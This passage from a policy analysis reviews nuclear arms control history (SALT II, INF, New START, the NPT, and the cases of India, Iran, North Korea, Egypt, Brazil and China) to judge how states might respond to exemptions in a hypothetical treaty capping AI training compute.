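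Allied forces shaped the text of SALT II, but they caused neither the failure to ratify it nor the end of its limits. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Both sides still said they would comply. Ronald Reagan ended American observance in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

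### British and French missiles before the 1987 treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in Geneva in November 1981. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO planned to station new American missiles there in response. Soviet negotiators argued that any fair count had to include the British and French missiles aimed at their country. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, offered to cut his medium-range missiles in Europe to the British and French total, which Moscow put at 162.

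The United States refused, arguing that Britain and France controlled their own forces and kept them for their own protection, and that bilateral talks could not limit them. Britain and France also refused to join the deal. In November 1983, the first American missiles arrived in West Germany and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

The British and French missiles had made agreement harder, but they did not cause the walkout. They had been in place throughout the two years of talks, and the timing of the walkout fits the American deployment.

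Later events are better evidence. Negotiations resumed in 1985, and in January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev asked only that Britain and France not increase their arsenals. By the Reykjavik summit that October, he had dropped this condition too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and placed no limit on British or French forces.

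Those forces were becoming more dangerous to the Soviet Union during this period. France was fitting its submarines with missiles that carried six warheads each, and Britain had ordered the American Trident missile. Even so, Moscow dropped its demand to count them, because Gorbachev wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had. This suggests that a demand to count a rival's allies may be better evidence of how much a government wants a treaty than of how much danger those allies pose.

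### West Germany's Pershing IA missiles

The Soviet Union was more persistent about a much smaller force, West Germany's 72 Pershing IA missiles. These had a range of about 740 kilometres, and the United States kept control of their nuclear warheads. Once the 1987 talks had expanded to cover missiles of that range, Soviet negotiators insisted that the German ones be eliminated. American negotiators replied, as they had about the British and French missiles, that a treaty between two countries could not cover a third country's weapons.

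By summer the Pershings had become one of the main obstacles to the treaty. West German chancellor Helmut Kohl announced on 26 August that he would scrap them once the superpowers had eliminated their own missiles of this type. The treaty did not limit West Germany's missiles, but a protocol arranged for the disposal of the American parts that carried their warheads. The superpowers signed the treaty in December, and West Germany later dismantled its missiles.

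Allied forces did affect the outcome here, because they delayed an agreement and Moscow got the concession it wanted on them. No one can know whether Gorbachev would have given up the treaty over 72 missiles, since Kohl's decision meant he never had to choose. He had already given way on the larger British and French forces, so he might have given way again.

American control of the warheads probably made the Soviet argument stronger. No Pershing could deliver a nuclear warhead without American consent, whereas Washington could not fire a French missile. An exemption for the German missiles would have left American warheads in Germany, on missiles of a type the treaty banned for the United States. A data centre with an Emirati owner but American chips, operators and customers would raise the same objection. But other factors could also explain why the German and French missiles were treated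 differently. The Pershings were few and old, which made them easy to give up, and any German role in nuclear weapons alarmed Moscow for historical reasons.

Kohl's method might also be useful in an AI dispute. He made his own promise, conditional on what the superpowers did, so Washington did not have to sign away an ally's property and Moscow did not have to accept an exemption. The UAE could promise to keep its training runs below the cap as long as the United States and China did.

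### Putin's reference to British and French arsenals

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation on 21 February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine. He said that before returning to the subject, Russia had to understand how to account for the British and French arsenals as part of NATO's "combined striking capability" (Interfax's translation, in *Before revisiting New START problems*).

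Putin gave other reasons first in the same speech. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases, called it absurd for NATO to demand inspections of Russian nuclear sites under those conditions, and said the West was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". He then argued that NATO's joint statement urging Russia to comply amounted to a request to join the treaty.

An analysis from the Swedish Institute of International Affairs called the NATO statement an excuse. NATO had commented on American-Russian treaties many times before, and Moscow had never treated this as an application to join them. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2023) was harsher, presenting the speech as an attempt to blackmail the West. OSW published this on the day of the speech, in a country that strongly supported Ukraine, but its suspicion fits the timing. British and French weapons were outside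 New START when Russia signed it and when Russia agreed to extend it in early 2021. Britain raised the ceiling on its warheads that March, and Putin waited almost two years before objecting.

Russia's behaviour also doesn't fit well with a strategic reason for the suspension. If allied arsenals had left Russia short of weapons, it would probably have used the suspension to deploy more. Instead, it stopped the treaty's data exchanges, and inspections, which had been halted since the pandemic, did not resume. Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though neither could fully check the other without inspections.

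In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Reuters' *Kremlin says British and French arsenals must ultimately be part of nuclear disarmament talks* reported that his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia and the United States should talk first and bring in the other two arsenals later. Russia was therefore willing to keep limiting itself while Britain and France remained free to build. The war in Ukraine and Russia's wish to pressure the countries arming Ukraine explain the suspension much better than the British and French arsenals do, which served mainly as a public justification and a bargaining demand.

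Russia has continued to make this demand since the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In an undated report by TASS, the Russian state news agency, Peskov said that further discussions would be impossible without considering British and French forces. He repeated in October that Russia and the United States could not ignore them, according to RIA Novosti's *Peskov Answers a Question About Russia-US Dialogue on Strategic Stability* (2026).

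### China as the power outside the treaty

Forces outside a treaty may also have mattered more in the end of New START, where the outside country was China. After the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, said that a "bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" in 2026, Fox News reported. He pointed to China's unrestricted build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China is not a formal ally of Russia, but its build-up raised the same problem for Washington that a US partner's growing compute would raise for Beijing under an AI cap.

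China had at least 600 warheads and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023, according to research institute estimates cited by Tandon (2026) in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*. British and French forces were much more stable. A government bound by a fixed limit has more reason to worry about an outsider whose arsenal keeps growing than about one whose arsenal is stable, and American officials said openly that China's growth worried them. China was not the only reason New START ended. The treaty could not be extended again, and Donald Trump also complained that it was badly negotiated and that Russia was violating it.

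Beijing rejected the American demand, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller than the other two. It still held that position when the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their joint declaration promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Under an AI treaty, an Emirati diplomat could similarly argue that a country with 10 units should not have to accept the same restrictions as two countries with 100 each.

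### Why chips could matter more than submarines

The Soviet Union could lose the argument in all of these disputes and still be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack. In 1972 it had over 1,500 land-based long-range missile launchers, besides those on its submarines. The 144 launchers it attributed to Britain and France could kill millions of people, but they could not stop it from destroying both countries in return. Once a state is sure it can retaliate, additional warheads on the other side change rather little.

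Nobody knows whether computing power works the same way. If AI systems improve slowly as compute grows, a 40% advantage might give American laboratories only slightly better products. If AI systems did much of the work of developing their successors, a modest advantage could grow with each generation until China could not catch up. Chinese leaders who believed this would also value later years of cooperation less, since the contest might be over by then.

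Chips are also easier to share than submarines. Britain never lent its missiles to the US Navy, and doing so would have attracted attention. A data centre can switch customers overnight without any change visible in satellite images. The Soviet record is therefore a weak guide to how China would respond to a large training campus that American laboratories could use at will. It is a better guide to China's response to a French or Israeli site that works for its own government and has little computing capacity to spare.

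The example represents all of this uncertainty with one number, the 0.05 points that China loses for each redirected unit. If the true loss were 0.01 points, Washington could redirect all 40 units and the required weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, even if those units hurt China only under restraint.

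## How states have used nuclear double standards

The Soviet Union was nearly as powerful as the United States when it complained about the weapons of US allies. Complaints about the NPT have mostly come from weaker states, and the favours they object to have lasted for decades. Governments were calling the treaty unfair before it took effect in 1970, yet North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal. If double standards often drove states out of agreements, the NPT should have lost more members.

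### Unequal text and unequal treatment

One complaint concerns the treaty's text, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire the bomb and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament. China joined in 1992 as one of the favoured nuclear-weapon states.

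The other complaint is that Washington treats some states more gently than others. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, made both complaints in an April 2026 discussion on Al Jazeera. As Mousavian (2026), in *Aljazeera Panel Discussion*, put it, the nuclear powers have failed to disarm and are expanding their arsenals. He added that major powers keep strategic ties with Israel, India and Pakistan, which have the bomb outside the treaty. Brazil and Japan enrich uranium without objection, he said, while Iran faces demands to stop. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb.)

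If an AI treaty included an annex favouring a Gulf campus, China's objection would resemble the first complaint, because China would have signed the unequal text. A US partner that stayed outside the treaty and built what it liked would resemble Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

NATO's nuclear sharing falls between the two. Iran told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that five non-nuclear states host about 100 American nuclear weapons and train pilots to use them, and called this a breach of the treaty. The United States answers that it keeps control of the weapons in peacetime. American officials had shown the Soviet Union this reading of the treaty before it opened for signature in 1968, which makes it harder to call the arrangement a later betrayal.

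### What Washington tolerates in Israel

Israel has never joined the NPT and neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Outside analysts usually estimate that it has about 90 warheads. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help and probably assembled its first devices around the time of the 1967 war. President John F. Kennedy pressed for inspections, and American scientists visited Dimona several times in the 1960s, but the visits did not stop the weapons work.

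Richard Nixon took a softer line. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in September 1969. Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and Washington would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Nobody has published a record of their conversation, but declassified memos fit Cohen's account. In July, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had suggested that Washington might settle for keeping Israel's possession of nuclear weapons from becoming an "established international fact". The visits to Dimona ended the same year.

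The United States has also shielded Israel from diplomatic pressure. In 1995 it co-sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which helped persuade Arab states to accept the NPT's indefinite extension. In 2010 it agreed to a 2012 conference on such a zone, but later announced that the conference would not take place. At the 2015 Review Conference it blocked consensus over a proposal for a similar meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

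This leniency does not in itself breach the NPT. The treaty forbids the United States to give anyone nuclear weapons or to help a non-nuclear state make them, but it does not require the United States to punish a country that stays out. Israel did not breach the treaty either, because it never joined. Arab governments have therefore had a strong complaint about fairness for more than fifty years, but not a good legal case for leaving. China could be in the same position if a US partner stayed outside an AI treaty.

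### The 2008 waiver for India

India received a more formal favour. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States and other exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules on nuclear sales. From 1992 the group required most buyers to place all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, which India could not do without opening its weapons plants to inspectors.

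George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh, the Indian prime minister, agreed in 2005 to get round this rule. After heavy American lobbying, the group's 45 members waived it for India on 6 September 2008. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and continue its moratorium on tests. It did not have to join the NPT, stop making material for bombs or open the other eight reactors to inspectors.

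Supporters of the US-India nuclear deal said it brought India partly into the nonproliferation system. The United States also wanted a counterweight to China and a share of India's reactor market. Critics objected that India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and now had much of the nuclear trade that other countries had given up nuclear weapons to get.

No NPT member left the treaty over the 2008 waiver for India. China did not block the consensus and continued supplying reactors to Pakistan. The waiver is an unusually good test of whether exemptions drive members out because it was new. Members had known about Israel's position for decades, but no state that joined in 1970 could have anticipated the waiver. The test is limited, however, because the waiver did not make most members less secure. Pakistan, which had the most to fear from a larger Indian arsenal, was not in the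 treaty and so could not leave it.

### India's "nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the NPT, calling it discriminatory, but it had begun studying nuclear explosives before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Over the following year, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed Indian scientists to begin this work. Indira Gandhi approved building a device in 1972.

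India's complaint was therefore early and probably sincere, but it justified staying out of a treaty rather than breaking one. The complaint also did not come before India's interest in the bomb, which grew after China's test.

India tested five more devices in May 1998. In a letter to Bill Clinton, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the tests mainly as a response to threats from China, a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India, and from Pakistan. A few months later Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to Vajpayee, gave unfairness more prominence in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", a *Foreign Affairs* article for a much wider audience. He argued that a few powers could not keep the bomb indefinitely while denying it to everyone else.

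India's complaint about unfairness may still have been more than a pretext. In 1995, members extended the NPT indefinitely, making its division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. A year later India rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, partly because the treaty set no timetable for disarmament. Indian officials also feared that the ban would end their chance to test. The unequal rules may well have led India to test sooner, even if it wanted a bomb because of China and Pakistan.

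### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, and its reactor at Yongbyon started operating the next year. IAEA inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias among IAEA officials.

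North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it agreed to freeze its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its notice, claimed that only one day of the three-month notice period remained, and accused the IAEA of serving the United States. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

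Of all the cases, North Korea's complaint about bias looks most like an excuse. Its suspicious plutonium work came before the complaint, which followed a request that might have exposed that work. But its withdrawal notices also mentioned the American military threat, which may have been a real motive for North Korean leaders. George W. Bush had named their country in his "axis of evil" speech a year before the second notice.

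### Iran before the strikes

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and its objection to Israel's arsenal is older than the Islamic Republic. In 1974 the Shah's government joined Egypt in proposing a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

Iran's weapons-related work began during its war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons and had its own nuclear programme. Iran obtained centrifuge designs from a Pakistani smuggling network in 1987, and the IAEA later concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives until 2003. An exiled opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders revealed another at Fordow in 2009. A hidden facility can't serve as a public protest against unfair treatment, so the secrecy suggests that Iran had a strategic reason for the work. Iranian officials used the double-standard argument mostly to defend the programme after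 others had exposed it.

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67% and admitted more inspectors. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump pulled the United States out in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and about a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% usually needed for a bomb. Iran could point to a specific American act, and it said it was responding to the lost sanctions relief. American treatment of Israel had not changed in a way that would explain the timing.

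### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. The three sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 with the killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader.

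La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026) reports that inspectors still can't visit Iran's bombed sites and don't know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, possibly enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. They did visit the Bushehr power plant in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

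Iran nevertheless remained in the NPT in early December 2026. Its foreign ministry said on 23 November that Iran had made no decision to leave, Sputnik reported. Iran's ambassador to Pakistan repeated this in a CNN interview but acknowledged growing public pressure to withdraw, according to Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

Pressure to leave the NPT has reached senior Iranian bodies. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the Supreme Leader, asked the government to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said members had already registered bills and would pass one quickly once the state decided.

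For now Iran is withholding inspections while keeping its membership. It told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while it faced American military threats (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*), but said it was "firmly committed" to full compliance once conditions allowed (The Insider, *AP*, a Russian summary of the Associated Press report). Iran, China and Russia jointly argued that the attacks had made normal inspections unworkable (Al-Manar, *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*). Iran denies breaking its obligations, but the IAEA's board disagrees.

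A partial suspension of an AI agreement might look much like this. Tehran also fears that the United States could use inspectors' information to choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA. Chinese officials could raise a similar fear about data centres under MIRI's draft, which allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

### What changed Iran's debate

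Iranian officials often bring up Israel. President Masoud Pezeshkian told the UN General Assembly that "the atomic bomb is in Israel, but the inspectors are in Iran", as quoted in Mehr News Agency's *Iran does not seek nuclear weapons*. Iran's foreign ministry accused the head of the IAEA of ignoring Israel's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Press TV's *‘Unmistakable double standard’* (2026)).

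Iranian officials have tied leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to US behaviour and renewed attacks rather than to Israel's status. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. He also said that Iran might leave if attacks resumed. Members of parliament introduced an urgent withdrawal bill in late March 2026, about a month into the war. Israel had been outside the treaty throughout Iran's 56 years of membership, so its status cannot by itself explain why the demand for withdrawal grew that spring.

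The war created a new double standard, because Israel and the United States bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards and many Western leaders declined to condemn the attacks clearly. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, predicted before the Review Conference that this would prompt accusations of double standards. Iranians who favour withdrawing from the NPT may see the attacks and the treaty's unfairness as a single grievance. An opinion article in Kayhan, a hardline newspaper, cited the NPT's two classes of states, Israel's arsenal, the attacks and the treaty's withdrawal clause together. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the Paydari Front, a hardline party, cited both the treaty's "haves and have-nots" and the need for deterrence in an October statement.

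The idea of leaving also predates the attacks. Iranians were already debating a change of nuclear policy in 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *Iranians debate whether its time to develop nuclear weapons*. Mousavian writes in his latest book that senior leaders had long considered withdrawal, which Alfoneh, an analyst of Iranian politics, took as a sign that the inclination might be more than a bargaining tactic. The strikes may have strengthened a wish that already existed.

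Mousavian himself wants Iran to stay in the treaty. In an article for the journal *Middle East Policy*, reported by the Iranian site Tabnak, he called the double standards old and serious but said the decision should depend on whether leaving would make Iran safer, which he thought it would not. According to a summary by Gooya News, he argued that enemies might treat withdrawal as a step towards a bomb and attack before Iran had one, and that China and Russia would find it harder to defend Iran diplomatically. Analysts told DW that threatening to quit might give Tehran more leverage than quitting.

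China would be much safer than Iran. It already has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it wouldn't need another power to defend it at the Security Council, where it has a veto. Iran's hesitation is therefore little reassurance that China would also hesitate.

### Egypt and Brazil complained and stayed

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but put off ratifying it for over twelve years, largely because Israel had not joined. It ratified in 1981, although Israel still had not joined, partly because it wanted to buy power reactors. In April 2013 Egyptian diplomats walked out of an NPT meeting in Geneva to protest that the promised conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place, but Egypt did not withdraw from the treaty.

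Egypt has instead refused further commitments. It has declined the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places. It also stayed out of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's nuclear weapons, and signed the test-ban treaty without ratifying it. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had itself failed to declare some small nuclear experiments, but the IAEA's board did not find it in non-compliance.

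Egypt had other reasons to keep its main promise, such as peace with Israel since 1979 and more than $1 billion a year in American military aid. A government may deeply resent an exemption and still comply because it would lose too much by breaking the rules.

Brazil objects mainly to the NPT's division of states into two classes. Its military rulers refused the treaty as discriminatory and ran a secret nuclear programme that might have led to a bomb. Civilian government returned in 1985, and Brazil and Argentina agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998. The treaty was still as unequal as it had been in 1968, so Brazil must have changed its policy for other reasons, probably the end of military rule and better relations with Argentina.

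Brazil has also declined the Additional Protocol, which allows stronger inspections. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. But Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and nuclear-powered submarine project from outside scrutiny, so it might have refused the protocol even if the treaty were fair.

### The failed Review Conference of 2026

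NPT members meet every few years to review the treaty and try to reach consensus on a final document. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April and ended on 22 May, when its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the final draft forward because it lacked consensus.

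Viet named as a very important reason a paragraph stating that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the paragraph and objected that the text no longer included an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

The drafters had already softened the text by removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, and all mention of North Korea's disarmament, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

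Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blamed the deadlock on one regional issue, Iran, and compared it with the failures of 2015 and 2022. That explanation may be slightly too simple, since Viet reported difficulties with more than one section and Jiji Press mentioned disagreements over disarmament. The two earlier failures also show that complaining states aren't the only ones that block texts. The United States did so in 2015 to protect Israel, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied.

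After the failure, members had the same legal duties as before. They had missed a chance to add to them for the third time in a row.

### New obligations and old ones

| State | Weapons-related steps | Double-standard argument | Other motives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Studies from the mid-1960s; tests in 1974 and 1998 | From the 1960s | China, Pakistan, prestige | Never joined the NPT; refused the test ban |
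| North Korea | Reactor from 1986; undeclared plutonium found in 1992 | 1993, after inspectors demanded access | Fear of attack, bargaining | Broke the rules, then announced withdrawal |
| Iran | Secret centrifuge work from 1987 | From 1974 over Israel; later to defend its programme | War with Iraq, sanctions, the recent attacks | Broke inspection rules; still a member |
| Egypt | No known weapons programme as a member | Throughout its membership | Peace with Israel, US aid | Stayed; refused the Additional Protocol |
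| Brazil | Secret programme, abandoned before it joined | From the 1960s | Military rule, then technical secrecy | Joined in 1998; refused the Additional Protocol |

These cases moderately support the idea that double standards lead states to refuse new obligations more often than to break existing ones. India, Egypt and Brazil all cited unfairness when they refused to sign new agreements. North Korea and Iran broke existing commitments, but both did so secretly at first and had strong reasons that had little to do with fairness.

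One would expect this pattern even if governments cared only about practical consequences. Refusing to sign a protocol is legal and usually brings little punishment, while breaking the NPT can bring sanctions or military strikes. A mild grievance could therefore be enough to make a state refuse a protocol but far too weak to make it break the treaty. The pattern may also make complaints about double standards seem more influential than they are, because a state that dislikes inspections for commercial reasons can say it is standing up for equality, as Brazil perhaps does.

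States have also accepted new obligations despite double standards. About 140 have brought the Additional Protocol into force, and all the non-nuclear states among them accepted stronger inspections while the five nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The UAE, which is in the same region as Israel, did so in 2010. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with Washington, it also promised not to enrich uranium, but it could ask to reopen the agreement if the United States later gave another non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms. Similar wording in an AI treaty would let China claim any favour that Washington gave a partner, which would give Beijing an alternative to leaving over an exemption.

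### How far the comparison reaches

There are only five cases, and only two of them involve breaches of the NPT. Two breaches are too few to rule out a large effect from double standards. Even if double standards were the main cause of half of all breaches, there would be a one-in-four chance that two breaches picked at random both had some other main cause.

Adding other offenders would also complicate the result. Iraq was an NPT member when it secretly sought a bomb in the 1980s. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied captured Iraqi recordings and found that Saddam Hussein hoped a bomb would let Arab states fight Israel without fear of its nuclear weapons. Israel's tolerated arsenal itself gave Iraq a strategic reason to cheat, and Beijing might have a similar reason if it feared a large American-run campus in the Gulf.

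Most of the evidence about motives also comes from the governments themselves. They have reason to talk about justice in public and security threats in private, but private documents can mislead too. Vajpayee, for example, may have stressed China in his letter to Clinton because he expected this to win American sympathy. The timing of decisions is better evidence, but it may not reveal a long-standing grievance that made a government more willing to break the rules.

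China would have more bargaining power than any of the five states. None of them could have prevented the NPT, but an AI limits agreement would probably collapse without China. Beijing could therefore demand changes to the agreement, while Egypt could only protest by walking out of a meeting.

Compute also differs from bombs in that a fixed training cap weakens as technology improves, which makes a refusal of new obligations more dangerous. The NPT's ban on acquiring a bomb doesn't weaken this way, so Egypt's refusal of stronger inspections leaves its main promise intact. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would after three years permit models that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. If China kept every existing promise but refused to lower the cap until Washington ended an exemption, the agreement might restrain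 very little within a few years, even though nobody had broken it.

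## How China has answered American favours to others

Washington has often favoured other countries, and China, unlike Egypt or Brazil, was strong enough to act in response. The United States sold fighter jets to Taiwan, opened nuclear trade with India, and supported nuclear-powered submarines for Australia and South Korea. China usually protested or suspended talks, though it also supplied Pakistan with missiles in one case and reactors in another. Its harshest economic measures since 2024 followed American restrictions on China itself.

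### Fighter jets for Taiwan in 1992

On 2 September 1992, two months before an election, President George H. W. Bush announced that Taiwan could buy up to 150 F-16 fighter jets. The United States had promised in a 1982 communiqué to gradually reduce its arms sales to the island. China's Vice Foreign Minister, Liu Huaqiu, said the sale "completely violates" that promise and interfered in China's internal affairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China May Skip Arms Talks Over Taiwan Jet Deal*.

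An American official replied that the United States had reserved the right to supply spare parts for Taiwan's old jets and could no longer find any, so it had to supply new planes. This was a broad interpretation of that right. The sale also let the manufacturer, General Dynamics, keep about 5,800 workers in Texas.

Liu threatened to leave arms control talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who had been discussing limits on weapons sales to unstable regions, especially the Middle East. China carried out the threat. The talks never produced "a major new control regime", according to *Conventional Arms Transfers to the Third World, 1985-1992*, a study for the US Congress.

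China may have wanted to leave the talks anyway, since it sold weapons in the Middle East and had resisted proposals to announce such sales in advance. But a Western diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that the talks had made excellent progress and reached a preliminary consensus. Liu's threat also came the day after Bush's announcement, so the jet sale probably determined at least its timing.

China treated France more harshly for a smaller sale. When France agreed to sell Taiwan 60 Mirage jets later that year, Beijing closed the French consulate in Guangzhou and shut French companies out of the city's metro project. In 1994 France promised to stop approving new arms sales to Taiwan. China depended much more on American customers than on French ones, which may explain the difference.

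Taiwan is an imperfect comparison for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because Beijing considers Taiwan Chinese territory and has no such claim in the Gulf. It would probably have objected to the F-16s even if Washington had sold the same jets to everyone.

### Missiles for Pakistan

In late 1992 China reportedly delivered to Pakistan more than 30 M-11s, short-range ballistic missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead. According to a 2010 post by the blogger thamanjimmy, *U.S. Approval of Taiwan Arms Sales Angers China*, many China experts believed the delivery was retaliation for the F-16s. The post is weak evidence because it names none of the experts and wrongly calls the missiles medium-range.

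China never gave the F-16 sale as its reason, and its missile dealings with Pakistan began before the sale. The United States had already sanctioned Chinese companies in June 1991 for helping Pakistan with the M-11 missile. Pakistan was also a paying customer and a useful counterweight to India.

A link is still plausible. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, China had pledged in February 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries. Washington lifted its sanctions the next month. If Chinese leaders thought the United States had later broken its promise about Taiwan, they might have felt less bound by their own promise about missiles.

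China also had room to argue about what it had promised. The guidelines restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China said the M-11 had a slightly shorter range but carried a heavier payload, so with a lighter warhead it could have exceeded the range limit. Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993, and the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons exports, listed the Chinese Ministry of Aerospace Industry among those affected.

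If the F-16s did prompt the delivery of the M-11s, China answered an American exemption with one of its own. The delivery probably broke a political pledge but not a treaty, because the control regime is voluntary and China was not a member.

### Reactors for Pakistan after the India waiver

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it accepted the group's rule against selling reactors to countries, such as Pakistan, that keep some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors. China had already committed to building a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and the other members let that project continue.

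In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its safeguards rule for India at Washington's request. Six weeks later Pakistan's foreign minister said China would help build two more reactors, Chashma 3 and 4.

Beijing did not ask the group for a similar waiver for Pakistan, arguing that an agreement it had made with Pakistan before joining the group already covered the new reactors. It added that the plants were peaceful and would be open to IAEA inspectors. American officials replied that the two reactors went beyond what China had disclosed in 2004. The group works by consensus and took no action. Construction began in 2011, and both reactors were running by 2017.

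The waiver for India probably made the project easier, but may not have caused it. China had agreed to build the first Chashma reactor in the early 1990s, and Pakistan had been asking for more since at least 2006. China's nuclear industry also wanted foreign customers. But the group's members were in a weak position to enforce their rule against China after setting it aside for India.

China did not mention India in its official case. By relying on an old contract, Beijing could help its partner without admitting that it was making an exception or accepting Washington's as legitimate. It might do the same under an AI treaty. If Washington let a Gulf campus exceed the cap, a large Chinese-equipped data centre might appear in Pakistan, and Chinese officials might say that the contract predated the treaty. The dispute would then be about the date and scope of a contract that outsiders might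 never have seen.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan did not breach the NPT, which allows such sales if inspectors can visit the reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not legally binding.

China has been firmer about further favours to India. When India applied to join the supplier group in 2016 with American support, China withheld its consent. It asked for common criteria for all countries outside the NPT, which could also have let Pakistan in. Because the group admits members only by consensus, China could easily keep India out.

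### Submarines for Australia

In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia get nuclear-powered submarines, under a partnership called AUKUS. American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. No state without nuclear weapons had ever operated a nuclear-powered submarine.

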